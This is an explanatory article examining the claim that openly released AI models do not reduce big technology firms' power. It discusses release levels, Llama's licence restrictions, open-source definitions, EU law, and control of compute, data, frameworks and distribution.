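# The argument that "open" AI does not decentralize power

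## What do the critics of "open" AI claim?

Developers of large AI models often publish part of what they build, so that outsiders can download a model, run it on their own machines and adapt it. The best-known argument that this does not reduce the control a few large technology firms have over AI comes from David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West. They hold that power in AI depends on computing power, data and access to customers, and that a firm can publish a model without giving up its advantage in any of them. They made the argument first in a preprint, *Open (For Business)* (2023), and then in a revised article in Nature, *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They disagree with companies, governments and many researchers, who describe publishing models as a way to reduce those firms' control.

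The word "open" comes from software. In the AI Now Institute's *The deceptive fantasy behind Llama 2 and other open source AI*, an interview about the preprint, West says that in the 1990s it meant people could read a program's source code and documentation, tinker with it, and use it widely without paying. For an ordinary program, the code and documentation are nearly everything there is to share. But a large AI model is made by a long computation on expensive chips over an enormous body of text, and the code is a small part of what goes into it.

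### What a release contains

The main part of a release is the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model. A model with downloadable weights is called open-weight, even if the developer publishes nothing else. The developer may also publish the training code, the training data, and documentation of how it built and tested the system. A licence sets out what others may do with the published material.

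*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts these parts into three groups by use: those that give access to the model itself, those that help outsiders analyse its risks, such as evaluation results, and those that help outsiders rebuild it, such as training code and configuration settings. The groups overlap, since nobody can rebuild the same model without its original training data.

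A developer can publish almost any mixture of these parts, so openness is a matter of degree. Solaiman, who works at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, described six levels on the basis of releases between 2018 and 2022:

| Level | What outsiders get | Example, as first released |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement | DeepMind's Gopher |
| Gradual or staged | Successively larger versions | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
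| Hosted | A page or chat window to type into | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Queries from their own software, sometimes limited customization | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All components | EleutherAI's GPT-Neo |

The most prominent fully open systems came from groups founded on the principle of openness, while large companies mostly stayed towards the closed end of the release spectrum. Solaiman had already named concentration of power as one of the things at stake in a release decision.

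Widder and his co-authors adopt this gradient and illustrate it with two models that were both called "open". Meta offered the weights of Llama 2 for free download, but it disclosed little about the training data and wrote its own licence, which the Open Source Initiative (the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software) does not recognize. The nonprofit EleutherAI published GPT-Neo under the long-established MIT licence, which the Initiative does recognize. It supplied the weights and detailed information about the training, and it had trained the model on the Pile, a public dataset it had built. On Solaiman's scale, Llama 2 is downloadable and GPT-Neo is fully open.

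In 2023 nobody had settled where "open source" begins on such a scale. The Open Source Initiative published its definition of open-source AI in October 2024. As Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) summarize it, the definition requires code, parameters and information about the data to be available under terms that let people freely use, study, modify and share the system. They also argue that a simple split between open and closed fits AI poorly because the systems and their development are so complex. The law article *Unbundling AI Openness* makes a similar criticism of policy debates, arguing that each component affects innovation, security, accountability and control differently.

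Lacking a definition, Widder and colleagues use 'open', in quotation marks, for any system with at least one component that outsiders can inspect, reuse or build on, and they mostly avoid the term "open source". Their usage deliberately includes claims they consider "borderline dishonest", such as Meta's. This breadth suits a paper about rhetoric, but readers have to check which systems each statement about 'open' AI applies to, because it may be true of a model that outsiders can reach only through a company's servers and false of GPT-Neo.

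The argument about power is separate from the complaint about openwashing, which means calling a system open when its licence or missing parts deny the freedoms the word implies. The openwashing complaint can be made about Llama 2 but not GPT-Neo, while the argument about power applies to both.

### The authors and the two versions

When the preprint appeared, Widder was at Carnegie Mellon University, where he earned his doctorate in computer science. He later moved to Cornell and then to the University of Texas at Austin, which announced his appointment in *The iSchool Welcomes Prof. David Gray Widder* (2025). West was managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization in New York. Whittaker is president of Signal, the encrypted messaging service.

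The three told Lazzaro (2023), in *The ugly truth about ‘open’ A.I. models*, that lobbying prompted their work. Google, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub and a software trade association were pressing the European Union to exempt open-source AI from its AI Act. The three found this "curious", because by the lobbyists' own reasoning open AI would disrupt these same companies. This is suggestive but doesn't prove much alone. GitHub, for instance, hosts a great deal of open-source code and had an ordinary commercial reason to protect it, as the preprint points out.

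The critics' view of the industry predates the dispute about openness. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argued that the celebrated advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power concentrated in a few firms, not from scientific breakthroughs. She also argued that dependence on those firms gives them influence over academic research, which she compared to the US military's influence over science during the Cold War. The later argument follows quite directly from this view. If the firms' advantage comes from these resources, publishing a model does not remove it. The preprint also credits earlier scholarship on open-source communities, the commercial uses of open software and computing infrastructure, as well as Solaiman's work against a binary view of openness.

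The preprint that Widder and colleagues posted on 18 August 2023 includes a case study of OpenAI under the heading "openness as marketing". The company began in 2015 as a nonprofit that encouraged its staff to publish their papers and code. In February 2019 it withheld the full GPT-2, saying the model was too dangerous to release. Over the next few months it adopted a profit-making structure and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. It released the full model that November, after outside researchers had replicated it. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing competition as one reason.

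The preprint then takes up four claims from the policy debate.

- *Open AI is safer because outsiders can inspect it.* The authors agree in general. They add that the groups making this claim were seeking exemption from much of the documentation that inspection requires.
- *Open AI is a security risk.* They call the worry justified, but say its proponents leave unclear why a similar model rented from Microsoft or Google would be less dangerous.
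- *Open AI will reduce concentration.* Here they are harshest. Firms that adapt a published model are for the most part "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", running on its infrastructure and accepting its basic design.
- *Open AI is key to innovation.* True, they reply, but in a narrow sense, since most of that innovation consists of adjusting models that large companies trained.

The Nature version, published on 28 November 2024, is much shorter, at seven pages. It covers models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power, and adds newer material on the French developer Mistral's deal with Microsoft and on the chip maker Nvidia. Widder's faculty page at the University of Texas at Austin School of Information, *David Widder*, lists the article as a "Perspective", Nature's format for argument and synthesis rather than new experimental results, so its case depends on how well the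 authors interpret evidence that others gathered.

### Three benefits, each with a limit

The authors grant openness three benefits, and the preprint sets a limit to each.

Transparency is the ability to examine a system's code, documentation and data. With a public dataset such as the Pile, researchers can check what a model learned from. But they cannot work out from code and documents exactly how the model will behave in a given setting, which makes a model harder to vet than an ordinary program. Public code can also go unexamined. The preprint's example is Heartbleed, a grave flaw in the open-source encryption software OpenSSL. Two-thirds of the world's websites relied on OpenSSL, which received about $2,000 a year in donations, and the flaw went unnoticed in its public code. By contrast, Whittaker (2026), in *Open Source*, an interview for AI Now, describes security researchers and cryptographers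 who regularly review the public code of Signal, her own organization, and report problems. Heartbleed is therefore better evidence that scrutiny needs money and attention than that openness fails to help.

Reusability means that third parties have both the licence and the practical ability to use a system. Cost limits this, because a published model still needs computing power every time it produces an answer. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between releasing a component and making it accessible. It calculates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision took about $300,000 worth of chips, before servers and electricity. It also notes that a small model derived from the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer. Cost is therefore a real limit for the largest models and for services with many users, but a weak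 one for somebody with a modest task. It also changes with prices, unlike the limit on transparency.

Extensibility is the ability to build on a finished model, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it further for a particular task at a small part of the original cost. Fine-tuners cannot revisit the decisions that shaped the base model, the large model originally trained from scratch. The preprint calls these decisions "editorial". Of the three limits, this one seems to bear most directly on power. A company that builds on Llama can adapt it to a specialized task or change its style, but Meta decides what goes into the next Llama and whether to publish it.

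### A weaker claim and a stronger one

Two claims of different strength run through both versions, and the authors do not always keep them apart.

The weaker claim is that openness alone is not enough to spread power in AI. The preprint describes maximal openness as a necessary but not sufficient condition of any democratized AI field. (A footnote adds that more than one of the authors doubts whether AI can ever be democratized.) The abstract of the Nature article likewise says that "openness alone does not perturb the concentration of power in AI".

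The stronger claim is that openness, as large firms practise it, adds to their power. According to the preprint, some companies use open releases to set the standards that other developers follow and to benefit from the unpaid work of outside contributors, while the language of openness helps them resist regulation. The preprint says only that open AI, together with the exemptions large technology companies want, "could serve to further concentrate" their power unless someone checks it. The Nature abstract is more definite, but its claim is about the rhetoric around open AI, which it says people frequently use in ways that "exacerbate rather than reduce" concentration. Neither passage says that publishing weights must, in itself, make a large firm stronger.

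The two claims need different evidence. A clear case of open release spreading power while the ownership of chips, data and sales channels stayed the same would count against the weaker claim. The stronger claim requires a comparison with how much power the same firms would have had if they had kept their models closed, which nobody can observe directly. The preprint relies instead on precedents from software, which are mixed. Google released the Android operating system openly and came to dominate much of the mobile market, which fits the stronger claim. But IBM put $1 billion into the open-source system Linux in 1999 to take market share from Microsoft, among others. In that case openness served to weaken a dominant company, though the beneficiary the preprint describes was another very large one.

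A person can accept either claim and still favour open release. The preprint explicitly takes no position on whether openness in AI is good or bad in general, but argues against "pinning our hopes" on openness alone. Whittaker was still making that distinction in 2026. She said it is useful to be able to run a model on one's own premises, where confidential data need not go to a cloud provider, and to examine and extend a training dataset. Signal uses a small open-source model, running entirely on the user's device, to find faces in photographs so that users can blur them. She said openness "should be the floor", but she disagrees with people who expect it to break up the large firms' advantages in distribution and scale, because she thinks that expectation distracts from remedies that might.

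## Why do critics say that Llama's licence is not open?

Most of the argument over whether AI releases are open enough has concerned Llama, the family of models whose weights Meta published between 2023 and 2025 and promoted as open source. Critics say that Llama's licence breaks two of the ten conditions in the Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) uses to judge software licences. Point 5 forbids discrimination against persons or groups, and point 6 forbids restrictions on fields of endeavour, meaning the purposes for which people use the software.

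Meta wrote the licence itself and has revised it with new versions of Llama. Since Llama 2, it has let most people use, copy, modify and redistribute the models for free, for both business and research, but critics object to the exceptions.

### The exceptions, from Llama 2 to Llama 4

The best-known exception applies to large companies. In the Llama 2 licence, Meta (2023) required a company to request separate permission, which Meta may refuse, if its products and those of its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the model's release. For Llama 2 that month was June 2023, as Fortune (2023) noted in a report that described the clause as a move to lock out rivals. A start-up that reached 700 million users a year later would keep its rights to Llama 2, but its users would be counted again for each new version. The relevant month is August 2024 under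 Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and March 2025 under Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025).

This clause breaks point 5, however few companies it affects. But it is an odd example to use in an argument about power, because it burdens only very large companies. A licence that satisfied point 5 would have given ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, the same free use of Llama as a student. The clause lets Meta decide which of its largest competitors may build on its work.

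Meta has also restricted how developers use the text that Llama produces. Developers often train a new model partly on the outputs of an existing one, which is cheaper than collecting human writing. With Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta forbade them to use Llama's outputs to improve any other large language model. With Llama 3.1, it replaced the ban with a naming rule. Anyone who distributes a model trained on Llama's outputs must begin that model's name with "Llama", even if the model contains none of Meta's weights. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* gives the example of a developer who generates a synthetic dataset with Llama 3.1 405B, trains a separate model on it and must then call the result "Llama Xxxx". Under the Llama 4 licence, any goodwill that comes from using the name belongs to Meta.

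The old ban on using Llama to train other models is hard to reconcile with point 6 of the Open Source Definition, since training a model is a purpose like any other. The naming rule is harder to classify. The Definition lets an author require modified versions to carry a different name from the original, whereas Meta requires them to include "Llama" in their names. The OSI did not base its verdicts on this rule.

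Meta's licence includes an acceptable-use policy that lists forbidden purposes. Some are plainly harmful, such as fake reviews and impersonation, but others include useful work. Meta's own example is an electric company that wants help managing Burlington's grid, which the policy forbids because the grid is critical infrastructure. The OSI's first statement on the subject, *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, also objected to the limits on work with controlled substances, and even to the instruction to obey the law, since laws differ between countries and may be unjust. The OSI argued more generally that nobody can foresee what a technology will be good for. The Linux kernel ended up in medical devices, aircraft and rockets because its licence did not restrict where people could use it.

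From Llama 3.2 onward, Meta also refused to license its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals domiciled in the European Union or companies based there. The exceptions listed in the FAQ include European employees of American companies, who may work with the models, and European customers, who may use finished products that contain them. European firms could still use the text-only Llama 3.2 models, but Llama 4 Scout is multimodal, so the exclusion covers the whole model, as the notice in Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* (2025) confirms. The FAQ gives no reason for the exclusion.

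| Version | Month in which Meta counts users | Training other models on outputs | EU-based people and firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | June 2023 | Forbidden | No exclusion |
| Llama 3.1 | June 2024 | Allowed, with "Llama" at the start of the name | No exclusion |
| Llama 3.2 | August 2024 | Same as 3.1 | No rights to multimodal models |
| Llama 4 | March 2025 | Same as 3.1 | No rights to multimodal models |

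Under a less noticed clause, anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama or its outputs infringe their intellectual property loses the licence on the day they file. A publisher that used Llama in its newsroom and then sued over the use of its articles in training would have to stop using the model.

### The verdicts and Meta's defence

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) was fairly mild about Llama 2. It welcomed Meta's lowering of barriers and did not question the company's wish to protect itself from competitors, but said Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Its criticism was harsher by the time of Llama 3, when *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* accused Meta of openwashing and endorsed the Free Software Foundation's evaluation of the Llama 3.1 licence. The Foundation starts from "freedom 0", the freedom to run a program for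 any purpose. The Llama 3.1 licence does not grant that freedom, and in the OSI's view it also fails points 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition.

The second statement is too broad in describing the newer licences as excluding any person in the European Union from using the model. The exclusion covers only multimodal models and doesn't apply to end users. The rest of the verdict doesn't depend on this claim.

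Meta's FAQ now includes the question of whether Llama models are open source, but Meta doesn't answer yes or no. It calls the licence a "bespoke commercial license" that balances open access against protection from misuse, and it invites researchers and governments to write in for permission if they have a forbidden use in mind. Meta also says it cannot see what people type into a model they have downloaded, so the licence does leave users with some real independence from Meta.

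Concern about misuse is a reasonable defence of the acceptable-use policy. People can disagree about whether an electric grid should run on Llama, and a developer that worries about it has a motive other than profit. But this concern does not justify the 700 million threshold, because a company's number of users is a poor predictor of whether it will use a model dangerously. That clause makes sense as protection against competitors, which is how the OSI and Fortune both understood it.

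### What a definition should ask about training data

These objections would all apply to an ordinary program. The OSI's 2024 Open Source AI Definition adds a requirement specific to AI, that developers supply enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They must describe all the data, including any they cannot share, and say where others can get the parts that are public or for sale. They do not have to release the dataset itself.

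Some critics thought the OSI's compromise required too little. The Free Software Foundation holds that a machine-learning application is free only if its training data are free too. It accepts that a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold, say, medical records, but would still call the resulting system nonfree. Defenders of the compromise reply that a stricter rule would shut out whole fields, because privacy and copyright law often prevent anyone from republishing training data. Meta, by contrast, objected that no single definition could cover systems this complex.

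People who want to adapt a model usually need only its weights. Checking whether it memorized a private document, or was trained on the questions in a test, requires the training data itself, and a description of that data is a poor substitute.

The OSI has said that Llama fails its old definition of open source, which does not cover training data. Llama would also have trouble meeting the new definition. According to Meta's notice for Llama 4 Scout, the training data include public posts from Instagram and Facebook and people's interactions with Meta AI, its chatbot. Even with a full description of those conversations, an outsider could not collect them.

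*Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024), by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, assessed more than 40 models on 14 dimensions, from training data and documentation to licensing and means of access. Many systems that their makers called open source were open-weight at best, and many developers withheld information about their data. The survey covers an earlier generation of models. Its successor, the European Open Source AI Index, has separate criteria for each part of a release. According to OSAI Index's *Llama 4*, a project meets the licence criterion only if everything, including the data sources and the training code, has an OSI-approved licence. This is stricter than the OSI's own definition, under which some data may stay private.

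### Meta's releases in 2026

Meta's licensing has changed since Llama 4. Simon Willison, a software developer who tracks these licences on his blog, wrote in April 2025 that Llama's terms were becoming a liability for Meta now that it had real competition (Willison, 2026, *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*). In April 2026 Meta launched its next model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights (Fortune, 2026). It returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model designed to run on a laptop. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) lists the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard OSI-approved licence. Apache 2.0 has no user threshold, no list of forbidden purposes and no exclusion of Europeans.

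Amanda Brock, who heads the British open-technology body OpenUK, called Muse Glimmer's licence a true open-source licence, but said the model is not fully open source because Meta kept back the training data and code (Saini, 2026, *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*). Hugging Face nonetheless called Glimmer "open source" in the headline of its announcement, *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). That description is defensible under the old definition, which concerns licences, but not under the 2024 definition.

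Meta's terms have tightened as its models get stronger. In October it released a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the terms as the "Muse Model License with limited commercial terms". *Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that products built on the model must carry a visible notice, and that companies selling access to models need a separate deal with Meta once their revenue passes $20 million. Meta is keeping its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself.

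The revenue clause looks like another breach of points 5 and 6. But in its announcement Meta calls the model "open-weight" and never open source. A company that describes a restrictive licence accurately isn't openwashing.

### What the label is worth

The open-source label has legal value in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their models. Kitson (2026) explains in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Article 53 exempts open-source models from these duties unless they pose systemic risk. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

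Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence loses the exemption if it limits use to research, forbids redistribution, restricts use above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Llama's threshold of 700 million users therefore disqualifies it. The Commission is more lenient than the OSI on acceptable use, since it allows specific safety restrictions if they are proportionate and do not discriminate. Kitson presents Muse Spark Open as taking advantage of the exemption, but its separate deals for hosting companies make that doubtful. Muse Glimmer has a much stronger claim to the exemption.

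In 2023, Widder, West and Whittaker described lobbying for an open-source exemption. The exemption that lawmakers adopted in the EU AI Act does little for the most powerful models. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, and Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, so that model would have faced the full requirements even under a fully open licence. The exemption can still reduce large firms' paperwork when they release smaller models.

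In the United States, the argument has moved from what "open source" means to whether the government should restrict open weights. On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organizations published a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging the government not to crack down on open weights. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. Constantin (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that these three companies, which lead in closed models, would gain most from a crackdown. By 3 August, more than 270 organizations had signed the letter.

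Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, compares the letter with "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from the same week in which employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to slow development. Scott argues that the two letters complement each other, although they seem opposed: the first would spread customizable models through the economy and public life, and the second could make a few companies indispensable to writing the rules for the most advanced systems.

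Critics are right that the open-weights letter leaves out ownership. It asks for the freedom to download and modify models, and many of its signatories sell the chips or cloud services on which people run them. But a letter against a ban doesn't need to cover ownership, and two of the signatories, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, don't sell chips. Large firms also do not share a single interest in openness. Google was lobbying for open-source AI in Brussels in 2023, but three years later it was not among the letter's first signatories in Washington.

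### Models with permissive licences

The complaint about Llama's licence is limited because a developer can resolve it by choosing a less restrictive one, as several have. DeepSeek publishes its flagship, V4-Pro, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use it for any purpose. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, uses the same licence for GLM-5.3-Flash, and Alibaba offers Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0.

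The trend among the largest models is less clear. *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes new conditions on several flagship models. Moonshot requires a separate agreement for Kimi K3 from any company that sells access to models and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Alibaba set the threshold at $50 million for Qwen3.8-Max and extended the requirement to makers of coding and office assistants, which it also sells.

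Such clauses fail the Open Source Definition, as Meta's do, but they can have the opposite effect on power. A start-up that earns $19 million a year from hosting models owes Moonshot nothing, while a cloud company with revenue in the billions has to negotiate from the first day. Moonshot was reportedly asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from K3. Under an MIT licence, they could host the model without paying Moonshot anything.

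DeepSeek, by contrast, released new V4-Pro weights under the MIT licence on 13 August 2026. The same day, it raised the peak-hour price of the model's output on its own service from 6 to 27 yuan per million tokens (the fragments of text used for billing). According to leaked notes, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told investors that outside companies could not run the model as cheaply as DeepSeek does. The higher price gives those companies more room to compete, so his claim may not hold. The licence allows any of them to run the model, but they still need chips and engineers.

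## If anyone can download the weights, what keeps power with large firms?

A permissive licence gives everyone the right to run a model, but a company needs more than a licence to build its own model or sell one widely. Widder and colleagues examine the other requirements: computing power, data, the labour of preparing the data, and the software frameworks developers use to write AI systems. The AI Now Institute puts more weight on distribution, the channels through which a model reaches users. Open weights make a large difference to some of these requirements and almost none to others.

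### Compute

Developers need compute (chips and data centres) to train a model and to run it, which is called inference. When a firm publishes a model's weights, people who download them don't have to pay to train it again. But they still need compute for inference, and a rival that wants to train its own successor has to obtain all the compute for that training.

Ownership of compute has become more concentrated since the critics first wrote. Epoch AI, which tracks AI chips, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of global AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In 2023 the preprint cited an estimate that Microsoft would need $4 billion of infrastructure to add ChatGPT to its Bing search engine. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud and data-centre companies this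 year. Firms without data centres mostly rent from the same few owners. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*.

But owning the chips has not given these companies the best models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, and their models are better than those of most of the companies they rent from. The AI Now Institute replies that the hardware's owners profit anyway. Under the agreement it described in 2025, Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, on top of what OpenAI paid for Microsoft's services.

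Most of these data centres run on chips from Nvidia, which also owns CUDA, the software that lets programs use them. According to the preprint, developers write most training code for CUDA, which works only on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI's open alternative, Triton, also worked only on Nvidia's chips in 2023, but it has since gained support for AMD's. The weights themselves are a file of numbers, so any chip can run them if somebody writes the software. So far, Google is the main company to do without Nvidia's chips on a large scale. It holds about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and around three quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

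In January 2025, DeepSeek released an open-weight model comparable to OpenAI's latest and reported a far smaller training cost. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in a day, but the AI Now Institute argued that little had changed for the cloud companies. It expected cheaper AI to raise demand so much that total compute use would grow, an effect known as Jevons paradox, and noted that Amazon's and Meta's shares rose the day Nvidia's fell. It also argued that cloud companies benefit from scarce compute, because they control the supply, and from more efficient models, because their costs fall.

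This may be right, but it is hard to test an argument in which the same firms win under opposite conditions. Prices provide a partial test. The OECD calculates that quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. Sellers who face no competition rarely pass on savings of that size. But some model sellers are losing money to win customers, so today's prices may not last.

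### One organization, millions of users, or a new model

The compute an open-weight model requires depends on what somebody wants to do with it. Running a model requires chips with enough memory to hold its weights. Developers often compress each weight to 4 bits, or half a byte, which loses some accuracy. At that size, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 3.5 GB and fits on an ordinary laptop, while one with a trillion weights takes up 500 GB.

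A current NVIDIA server, the DGX B300, has eight GPUs with about 260 GB of memory each, or 2.1 TB in total. Two of these GPUs would just hold the trillion weights, but the model also needs memory for the text it is working on, and this need grows with the length of the text and the number of people using the model at once. Four GPUs is a more realistic number. The open-weight Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters, which take up about 340 GB at 4 bits. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide from the makers of vLLM, a popular program for running models, recommends four GPUs of the previous type, which together hold roughly twice that much. At the same ratio, a trillion-parameter model needs about 1 TB, which is four of the newer GPUs or half of one server.

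Getting infrastructure is no longer a serious obstacle for a hospital, bank or university that only wants to serve its own staff, because it can buy or rent half a server. The preprint said that deploying any large model for public use almost always meant leasing infrastructure from a large technology company.

Serving a model to the public is much harder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 GPUs at the end of 2025. About half of its compute that year went to inference, for around a billion users. If the same split held at the end of the year, OpenAI had the equivalent of one H100 running inference for roughly every 1,150 users. At that rate, a newcomer with ten million users would need about 8,700. This figure is rough, because other companies' models and their users' habits differ from OpenAI's.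 But even if it is several times too high, the newcomer would need thousands of chips, and would probably rent them from one of the companies it hoped to compete with.

Training from scratch also takes thousands of GPUs. According to Particle.news' *Mistral AI Releases Open-Weight Mistral 3 Models Under Apache 2.0*, Mistral says it trained Mistral Large 3 on about 3,000 Nvidia H200s. Eight H200s can run the finished model at 8 bits per weight. The training figure leaves out earlier experiments, which can use more compute than the final run. Still, 3,000 H200s are less than 0.2% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The preprint said that, with rare exceptions, only a few large technology corporations could create and deploy large AI systems at scale. That now looks too strong about creating them, because a well-funded start-up can do it, but the critics' case holds up better on deploying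 them to the public.

### Data and the labour behind it

The best known of the large public collections of training data is Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages that Amazon hosts. But before training on such a collection, developers have to remove duplicates and junk and decide how much of each source to include. Meta mixed seven datasets in varying proportions for the first Llama.

People also have to teach a model which answers are acceptable by comparing its outputs and labelling offensive ones. OpenAI hired workers in Kenya for this through the outsourcing firm Sama, and they read disturbing material for low pay. Widder and colleagues observe that companies seldom disclose such work, and that hardly anybody criticizes this as a lack of openness.

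Anyone who downloads the weights benefits from all this labour without paying for it or repeating it. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that five of eight kinds of research use, including compressing models and combining them, are possible only with the weights. But downloading the weights does not give a newcomer a list of the documents used in training, or the posts, searches and conversations that large platforms collect every day.

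Data is probably a weaker barrier than the critics suggested in 2023, because a developer can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). The AI Now Institute mentions a widespread belief that DeepSeek did this with OpenAI's o1, and considers this a reason to be less impressed by DeepSeek. If the belief is true, OpenAI also could not keep the value of its data and labelling to itself, even though its model was closed.

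Opening data can shift power towards those who are already powerful. The preprint quotes Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that builds language technology. Te Hiku declined to release its recordings freely because outside companies have the resources to exploit open technology and most Māori do not. Instead, it wrote its own licence based on the idea of guardianship.

### Frameworks

Developers build models with frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made code. Two open source frameworks have dominated: Google's TensorFlow, released in 2015, and Meta's PyTorch, released in 2017. PyTorch now belongs to a foundation under the Linux Foundation, but when the preprint appeared, three of PyTorch's four lead contributors worked at Meta and the fourth had worked there before.

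The critics say a framework benefits its sponsor because outsiders' work fits easily into the sponsor's products, and students and researchers learn the sponsor's way of doing things. Google also designed TensorFlow to work well with the chips it rents out. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), by Smith, Patel and colleagues including Widder, goes further and says that controlling a platform such as PyTorch lets its owner influence the direction of research across the field.

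Open weights don't reduce the influence that firms gain from controlling frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, since developers usually publish weights in a form meant for one of these frameworks. But this influence seems fairly weak compared with control of compute. TensorFlow had a two-year start and Google's funding, but most researchers still left it for PyTorch. OpenAI built its GPT models with PyTorch, so Meta's framework also helped one of Meta's main competitors.

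### Distribution

Mistral made its name by releasing open weights. In February 2024 Microsoft invested $16 million in the company and began offering its new flagship model, which had closed weights, through the Azure cloud. The critics see the deal as evidence that even a successful open developer ends up needing a large firm. Many businesses already buy their software through Azure, and without it an unknown supplier would have to win each of them separately. But in December 2025 Mistral released the weights of its flagship, Mistral Large 3, under an Apache 2.0 licence.

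The AI Now Institute expects distribution to matter more as models become cheap and interchangeable. Google can offer its Gemini models to everyone who uses its search engine, and Microsoft can add its Copilot assistant to office software that companies already use. Amazon runs a marketplace with more than a hundred models and earns money from hosting whichever one the customer picks, so a good open-weight model from another developer gives it one more product to sell.

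Open weights weaken a model supplier's hold over its existing customers. When OpenAI changed how programs connect to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced a costly move, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it indefinitely, because the developer cannot take it back. But open weights do little to help a new developer find customers.

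### How firms have gained from open software

Widder and colleagues rely mainly on four cases from the history of software to support the stronger claim that openness, as large firms practise it, adds to their power.

| Case | What the firm did | What it gained | Who lost ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Linux | Invested $1 billion in 1999 | Market share | Microsoft and sellers of proprietary Unix systems |
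| Google and Android | Bought Android in 2005, announced it as open source in 2007 | App developers, phone users and a strong position in mobile | Makers of earlier phone systems |
| Amazon and MongoDB | Began selling its own version of the MongoDB database in 2019 | Cloud revenue from other people's design | MongoDB |
| Meta and PyTorch | Released its internal framework in 2017 | Outside work compatible with its own systems | Google's TensorFlow |

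A large firm benefits in every case. IBM and Meta each gained at the expense of another powerful company, with Meta's framework displacing Google's. Only Amazon took business from a much smaller firm that had done the original work. MongoDB had already changed its licence in 2018 to make cloud companies either share their own code or negotiate, much as Moonshot now does with Kimi K3.

Android is the best evidence for the stronger claim. Britain's competition authority concluded in 2022 that Google and Apple effectively had a duopoly in mobile systems. It found that Android's open licence had encouraged competition among apps without making it any easier to build a rival operating system. The European Commission fined Google $4.3 billion over restrictions connected with Android. Google thus kept tight control even though Android's code was open, which is what the critics expect in AI. But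 without Android, Apple or Microsoft might have dominated phones alone, and it is hard to argue that this would have spread power more widely.

These cases were also chosen to illustrate how companies capture open projects, and they leave out projects that no large firm came to dominate, so they cannot show how often capture happens. Smith and colleagues give a more balanced account, in which open source has helped challengers in concentrated markets but dominant firms have also used selective openness to entrench themselves. In *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, Kelkar (2026) argues that the free software movement set out to free computer users but ended up freeing developers.

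Mark Zuckerberg explained Meta's motives for openness on a 2023 earnings call, telling investors that PyTorch had become the industry standard and that this made it easier to bring outside work into Meta's products. A leaked memo by a Google engineer made a similar point about the first Llama, whose weights had spread online after Meta shared them with researchers. The engineer wrote that outsiders building on Llama had given Meta "an entire planet's worth of free labor".

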